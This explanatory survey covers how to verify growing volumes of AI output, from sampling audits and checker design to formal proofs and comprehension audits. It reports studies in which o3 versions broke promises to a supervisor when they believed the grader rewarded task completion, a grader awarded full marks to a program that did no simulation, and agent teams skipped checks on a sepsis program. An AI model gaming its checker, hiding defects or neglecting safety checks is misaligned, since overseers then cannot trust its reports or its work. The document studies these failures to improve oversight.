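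A threshold for skipping checks can stop working when conditions change, as it did in a study of electricity grids. Grid operators need to know which single line failures would overload the rest of the grid. Simulating every failure in full takes too long, so they use a quick score to decide which simulations to skip. In *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*, Manoharan (2026) set a threshold on past data so that at most 15% of the skipped failures would cause an overload. When demand on the grid rose, the actual share reached 50% to 86% on two of three test grids.

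Adjusting the threshold as results came in did not solve the problem, because no threshold can separate dangerous cases from safe ones when both get the same score. On the largest grid, the quick score predicted no overload for 97% of the failures that caused one under heavy load.

Manoharan's remedy is to run the full simulation on a fresh random sample in every period and use the results to reset the threshold. If the score has become useless, the method simulates everything, which is slow but safe. In the tests, it kept overloads within the 15% limit and still avoided 29% to 75% of the full simulations. But that limit is very loose for most AI output. By the rule of three, a 1% limit would require about 300 checks in every period, with no errors found.

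Separate guarantees for different kinds of work require many more labelled examples than a single guarantee. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many a team needs for an 80% chance of showing that at most 10% of accepted outputs are wrong.

| Kinds of work, each with its own guarantee | True error rate | Labelled examples per kind | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 | 179 |
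| 50 | 5% | 450 | 22,500 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 | 670,350 |

The last row takes so much checking because a true rate of 9% is hard to distinguish from the limit of 10%. A team that can't repeat this after every model update can combine similar kinds of work, though this may hide a problem with one of them. It can also leave a larger safety margin. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) found that thresholds certified on ordinary data exceeded their error limits when the inputs changed. Setting a second threshold on data that imitated a change, and using the stricter of the two, led to the fewest violations, though the researchers noticed this only after seeing the results.

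### Producers that adapt to the checker

Training can make a checker less informative even if the checker never changes. If a model earns reward whenever the checker approves its work, it may learn to do the task well or learn what the checker approves. The two look the same as long as the checker rewards what the developers want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They made two copies each of an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained the other on documents that swapped the two preferences. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise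 to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's behaviour depended much more on the grader's supposed preferences. On 14 coding tests, the models also increasingly followed the grader's supposed style preferences, though the strength of the trend varied between tests. Højmark and colleagues studied intermediate versions without safety training, so released models may behave differently.

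Even a well-designed grader can leave a shortcut open. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a task that asked for a program to simulate fluid flow. The grader gave full marks to a 134-line program that did no simulation. The program evaluated formulas from the task description and always reported zero for one error measure. The researchers found this while auditing their grader, and their strongest candidate programs did contain real simulations. But a model trained against this grader would have earned full reward for the shortcut.

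Weaker pressure to raise a judge's scores may do little damage. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a model revised documents six times using one judge's feedback. That judge's scores rose, and judges from another model family also rated the documents higher. The test showed no sign of moderate or large gains that appeared only in the original judge's scores. However, six revisions by a model with no memory between them apply much weaker pressure than a long training run.

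A checker that wasn't used for training or retries gives a fairer test of quality. If the usual checker's pass rate rises from 80% to 95% while separate reviewers auditing a random sample still find defects in 10% of outputs, the model has probably learned to pass the checker rather than to produce better work. The audit stays informative only if the model isn't also trained to pass it. A capable model might also deliberately hide defects from its checker, which is another reason to keep some checks unpredictable.

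### Responsibility spread across several checkers

Adding checkers can make each one less careful. Two independent reviewers who each catch 80% of defects catch 96% between them. If each relaxes because the other is also looking, and their individual catch rates fall to 55%, together they catch about 80%, no more than one careful reviewer would.

AI agents can leave problems to one another too. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked single agents and teams of nine to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but doing both was impossible on the test data. In each team, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents.

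The teams' programs caught fewer cases than those of single agents. The teams' average was 59 percentage points lower with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and 36 points lower with Claude Opus 4.7, but the gap was five points or less with two less capable models. Catching more cases meant treating more patients at greater cost, so the gap reflects a different choice between catching cases and limiting cost, as well as any failure to check.

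Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed sick patients, and to fix the problem once they found it. Across all models, single agents' programs caught 24 percentage points more of the cases than teams' programs. After Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for those three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. This analysis is only suggestive, because a language model identified the behaviours from transcripts after learning how each run had turned out, and teams that tested their programs may have differed in other ways.

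The experiments with different team designs are stronger evidence. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Giving one agent responsibility for the finished program's safety, with permission to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points on average. Combining this with a written safety specification raised it by 32 points and was the most reliable remedy across models.

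Teams again did worse, by 3 to 17 points, in a second task that involved recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Diffusion of responsibility explained less of that gap, and naming a safety lead helped less consistently unless the team also had the specification. All the agents were Claude models, so teams of other models may behave differently.

*Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) reports a similar effect among people in an experiment at Meta. When programmers sent a change to a whole team instead of a particular reviewer, the system also named one of the three most suitable reviewers for a randomly chosen half of the 12,500 programmers. This reduced the time changes spent in review by 11.6%, without significantly reducing the time reviewers spent looking at each one. The experiment did not count missed defects, so it shows only that reviews finished sooner.

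## Can the amount of checking needed be reduced?

A good escalation policy makes the best use of a fixed number of review hours, but people still read a shrinking share of the output if it keeps growing. A team can also limit how much work it accepts, or ask for work in a form that takes less time to check.

### Limits on volume

Some open-source projects already turn work away. *The Final Bottleneck*, an essay on AI-written code, describes Pi, a project that automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers don't already trust. OpenClaw, another open-source project, had more than 2,500 pull requests open at the time. At half an hour each, one maintainer would need about 31 weeks of full-time work to read them, and many would be out of date by then. Pi's rule keeps the queue short without anyone reading the rejected code, but it shuts out newcomers with good fixes.

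Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, proposes that institutions such as patent offices and journals limit the total time their reviewers spend on review to a fixed amount, for example 100 hours a week. Reviewers would give each submission a full review, and whatever they didn't finish would wait until the following week. The proposal is meant for institutions where anyone can submit work, no program can settle whether the work is right, mistakes do serious harm, and a person has to answer for each decision.

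The institution also has to control what enters the queue, or the wait will grow without limit. Judging submissions by their content would take up reviewers' time or rely on an AI system that makes mistakes, so Naito's scheme only counts things. Each person, after proving their identity, may make a certain number of submissions. A score then estimates how much work each submission will take to review:

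$$S = \prod_i \max\left(1, \frac{f_i}{m_i}\right)^{w_i}.$$

Here $f_i$ is a count such as the number of pages or patent claims, $m_i$ is the median for past submissions, and $w_i$ is a weight. If every weight is 1, an application with twice the median number of claims, pages and references scores 8. One with ten times the median number of claims but very few pages and references scores 10, because counts below the median don't lower the score.

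Somebody must spend extra time on each submission that exceeds the allowance or scores too high. Naito's example is waiting two hours or more per submission at an office that checks identity. Naito doesn't recommend this and includes it only to show that such a rule is possible.

The case for limiting submissions rather than hiring reviewers rests on compound growth. If the review load grows by a fraction $g$ a year and capacity starts at $s$ times the load and stays fixed, the load overtakes it after

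$$t = \frac{\ln s}{\ln(1+g)}$$

years. At 30% growth, doubling the number of reviewers buys only 2.6 years. Halving the growth rate to 15% nearly doubles the time left, however long that is.

Naito simulated the full scheme with assumed growth rates. Overload typically began in year eight, compared with year five for an institution that only added review capacity. But if applicants learned to get around the score within about six years, the scheme beat adding capacity in fewer than half of the runs, and Naito thinks applicants with language models might need only a year or two. Patent applicants have adapted in a similar way before. After the European Patent Office began charging for extra claims in 2008, they filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection.

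The limit on submissions per person is more durable. In fields where volume grows by 50% to 100% a year, it beat adding capacity alone in about 80% of runs, if administering it took no resources away from review. But people may respond by putting more into each submission. In 2026, the preprint server arXiv introduced a limit of two submissions per person per month, which should show whether they do.

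### Cap the load or expand review?

*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) warns that raising barriers to entry can protect established researchers and suppress risky ideas. It proposes using AI to expand checking capacity instead. In its model, reviewers who can't verify a paper judge it by signals that are easier to see, such as a small benchmark gain or dense technical writing.

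Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers, each takes five hours to verify, and its reviewers have a total of 2,500 hours. They can verify half of the papers. The table shows what happens if AI doubles the number of papers.

| Response | Verified | Judged by appearance | Held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 1,500 | 0 |
| Cap admissions at 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Use AI to halve the time per check | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
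| Do both | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

A cap and faster checking both bring the verified share of admitted papers back to half, but only faster checking gets more papers verified.

You and colleagues measure how well a journal works by the correlation between a paper's score and its true value. If reviewers verify a share $q$ of papers, and their errors on the rest vary $r$ times as much as the papers' true value does, the correlation is

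$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (1-q)^2 r}}.$$

With $r = 1$, it falls modestly, from 0.89 to 0.80, when the verified share drops from a half to a quarter. You et al. are more worried about how authors respond. Polishing a paper's appearance helps its author only if nobody verifies the paper, so the same drop increases the benefit of polish by 50%. Once that benefit exceeds the benefit of even the first hour of real research, authors in the model do no real research. You et al. call this outcome inevitable, but it follows only if checking capacity stays fixed while output and the ease of imitation keep growing.

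You et al. want AI to produce evidence that people can inspect, for example by rerunning an experiment with different random seeds or looking for test data that leaked into training. They don't want it to imitate reviewers' scores, which would produce more verdicts without more checking. They also propose that journals audit a few accepted papers at random, to make fragile results risky for their authors. AI checks can be fooled, however, and You et al. cite an experiment at the NeurIPS 2024 conference in which an AI assistant helped authors comply with a checklist but would also accept made-up justifications.

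Naito answers the general proposal that AI should check AI, though without discussing their paper. A person who is accountable for a decision and relies on an AI checker that nobody has verified is certifying work that nobody has reviewed. Using a second AI system to verify the first only postpones the problem, because a person eventually has to verify one of them.

A checker must itself be verified, but that takes much less work than repeating all its checks. A person can examine a random sample of the outputs it accepted, and the sample size needed hardly depends on how many there are. Naito's argument is stronger when somebody is responsible for each case, since a patent examiner can't conclude from a low average error rate that a particular patent is sound. The number of errors can also rise while the error rate falls. In one of Naito's examples, AI triples the number of applications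 while better screening halves the error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half.

A bigger disagreement is about how long AI can keep speeding up review. Naito treats AI assistance as a limited boost, so a tool that doubles reviewers' speed delays overload by the same 2.6 years as doubling the staff. But if review speed keeps growing as fast as the load, overload never happens. Such growth seems more likely for checks that a computer can run than for judging whether an argument is important or new.

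The two proposals are compatible. The proposal by You and colleagues would also turn papers away early if their main claims don't point to data, code or a proof, and Naito also supports better tools for reviewers. A cap can protect reviewers almost immediately, but the institution has to delay or turn away more work each year. Even with the full scheme in place, half of the demand in Naito's typical run exceeded capacity by year ten.

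### Outputs built to be checked

Larger submissions take longer to review. Naito cites a study of more than 200,000 European patent applications in which those with more claims took longer to examine, whatever the outcome. This doesn't show that splitting work into smaller pieces saves time, since somebody still has to read all the pieces.

Splitting a code change into smaller ones reduces the total review effort if effort grows faster than length, as the model in *NOVA* allows. If effort grows with length to the power 1.5, for example, reviewing ten changes of 100 lines takes about two thirds less effort than reviewing one change of 1,000 lines. If effort is proportional to length, splitting saves nothing. Splitting can also hide a defect that appears only when two of the pieces run together. For documents, making fewer claims reduces the checking needed, but splitting does not. In Bańka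 and Chudziak's example, a reader needs 40 checks in total whether 80 claims are in one document or divided equally among eight.

Another approach is to link each claim to its evidence. Qian and Ge (2026), in *From Output Quality to Auditability*, give the example of an AI agent that reports a score of 58.1 for a new method on a mathematics test, compared with 52.3 for the old one. Both scores are correct, but they come from different versions of the test, so the comparison is invalid. A reviewer with an ordinary written report might rerun the new method, using 40 minutes of computing time, get 58.1 again, and miss the problem. If each score is linked to the settings that produced it, a program can compare the settings and find the mismatch in about three seconds.

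Those times are illustrative, and the links also take effort. Qian and Ge count the effort of preparing the output for checking, running the checks, and finding out whether the checks can be trusted. An AI agent can do most of the preparation, but an agent that misunderstood the experiment may link a claim to the wrong evidence. It may also learn to produce links that satisfy a checker without making the work better. Logs that the software writes automatically while an experiment runs are safer than links the agent adds afterwards.

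The measured benefits of tools meant to reduce checking are mixed. The display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed saved people time but barely improved their accuracy. Automated checks have worked better on narrow claims, such as the numbers that Nguyen and Bagci required their agents to link to code.

### What a proof checker settles

Formal proof goes furthest in reducing the checking people must do. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) explains that once Lean's *kernel*, the small program that checks proofs, accepts a proof, nobody needs to read it to know that its formal statement holds.

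Software can greatly reduce how much of a proof people need to read. *ProofVMM* (2026), a guide to auditing Lean proofs, cites a joint statement on the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, that Levent Alpöge released in November 2026. Someone who read one line a second for 40 hours a week would need more than two years to finish it. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) cites verification files from Andrew Sutherland at MIT, which record that six different kernels, the programs that check each step of a proof, accepted it and that it used only Lean's three standard axioms. Using several kernels guards against a bug in one of them. The axioms need checking because Lean lets an author declare any statement to be an axiom, so a proof could assume its own conclusion.

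People still have to judge whether the formal statement expresses what they intended. For example, a programmer who wants to prove that a program sorts lists might formally state only that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies that statement. Lean would accept the proof, and further checking by the kernel would not reveal the mistake.

A much subtler form of the same issue arose with OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. This theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and the proof shows that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts examined the proof. In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the proof's definitions and problem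 statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. Lausson (2026) reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that the committee planned to release the Lean version before 1,147 pages of other material.

On November 25, Douglas and colleagues reported that the theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. A computer had already confirmed that the proof was valid, but experts were still needed to establish that the announced result was right.

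The amount of this work that remains depends more on the statement than on the length of the proof. Mathematicians can state the Riemann hypothesis in a line or two, using definitions they have relied on for generations. To state a result about Yang–Mills theory, they also have to define what counts as a quantum field theory and what makes it the right one.

A proof checker also cannot show whose ideas a proof uses. The committee found that OpenAI's proof did not properly credit the earlier work it was based on. A similar dispute followed OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians. People also had to compare that proof with its announcement. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*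 reports that the claim in the published version was narrower.

Checks like these take time, so the Yang–Mills committee favours holding such material for a short, fixed period and then releasing it with an account of what it establishes. But the committee thinks the physics community should decide any such policy. Until the community does, the committee will release material without delay, and it has already published the rest of its material from OpenAI, marked as unassessed.

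### Why most software has nothing complete to prove against

The sorting example is easy to fix by also requiring the output to contain exactly the same items as the input, which makes the specification complete as far as the result goes. Few programs are this simple. A payroll system has to follow tax law, round amounts correctly, handle a lost connection halfway through a payment, keep salaries private, and make sense to the people who use it. Nobody writes all of this down in advance, and users often discover what they want only when they see the program do something different.

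Some requirements conflict. For example, more security checks may make a program slower, and the acceptable balance depends on who uses it. A proof about the code also relies on assumptions about hardware and outside services, which may be false or become false later.

Formal proof is most useful for software with short, stable specifications, such as a compiler or an encryption routine. Developers can also prove a single property of a larger program, for example that it never reads memory it shouldn't. Reviewers can then stop looking for that kind of defect, but they still have to check whether the program does what its users need.

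### Testing whether people still understand the work

All of these measures let people read less, and people who read less may stop understanding what they are responsible for. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They also studied open-source AI projects from 224 organisations and found that the amount of code submitted by a typical regular contributor rose by 183% between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Over the same period, human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate on pull requests that showed signs of AI use, and to 46% on the others.

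Multiplying these figures suggests that people wrote roughly as many comments as before, or slightly more, across almost three times as much code. The calculation is rough because it combines a median with pooled averages, and the number of comments measures understanding only indirectly.

Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits* for companies that use AI to do AI research. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and study it. At short notice, they then call the people responsible to a meeting of about 90 minutes, similar to a thesis defence. These people must explain the design, the code and the decisions behind them without using AI to work out their answers. No one person has to know everything, but someone must understand each important part. They don't have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does,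 since often nobody can.

If the team failed an audit, the company would have to pause releases that depend on the work until the team could show that it understood the work. Repeated failures would suspend the whole unit's permission to release anything. The company would then have a reason to produce no more than its staff can follow, so the audits would limit volume without setting a maximum number of submissions.

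The audits are meant to detect a widespread loss of understanding, which doesn't take a large sample. If staff fail to understand a quarter of the work, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they fail to understand 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. But a few dozen audits would be very unlikely to find one sabotaged experiment among thousands. A team can also understand its code well and still miss a defect in it.

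No company has tried the audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time (roughly 45 and 7 hours per audit), not counting the auditors' initial training. Companies could probably pay for that time, but few people have the expertise to do the audits. Auditors who depend on a company for income or access may also hesitate to fail it, and competition could push companies to weaken the standard.

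The slowdown would be hard to justify if AI reviewers became more reliable than people who understand the code. Bodkin and colleagues reply that companies should keep requiring human understanding until they have strong evidence that AI review is safe without it.

A pilot in which every team passed would be hard to interpret, because either the staff understood their work or the auditors couldn't tell that they didn't. The pilot's organizers could test the auditors' judgment by secretly including a few teams that have to explain work they had no part in.
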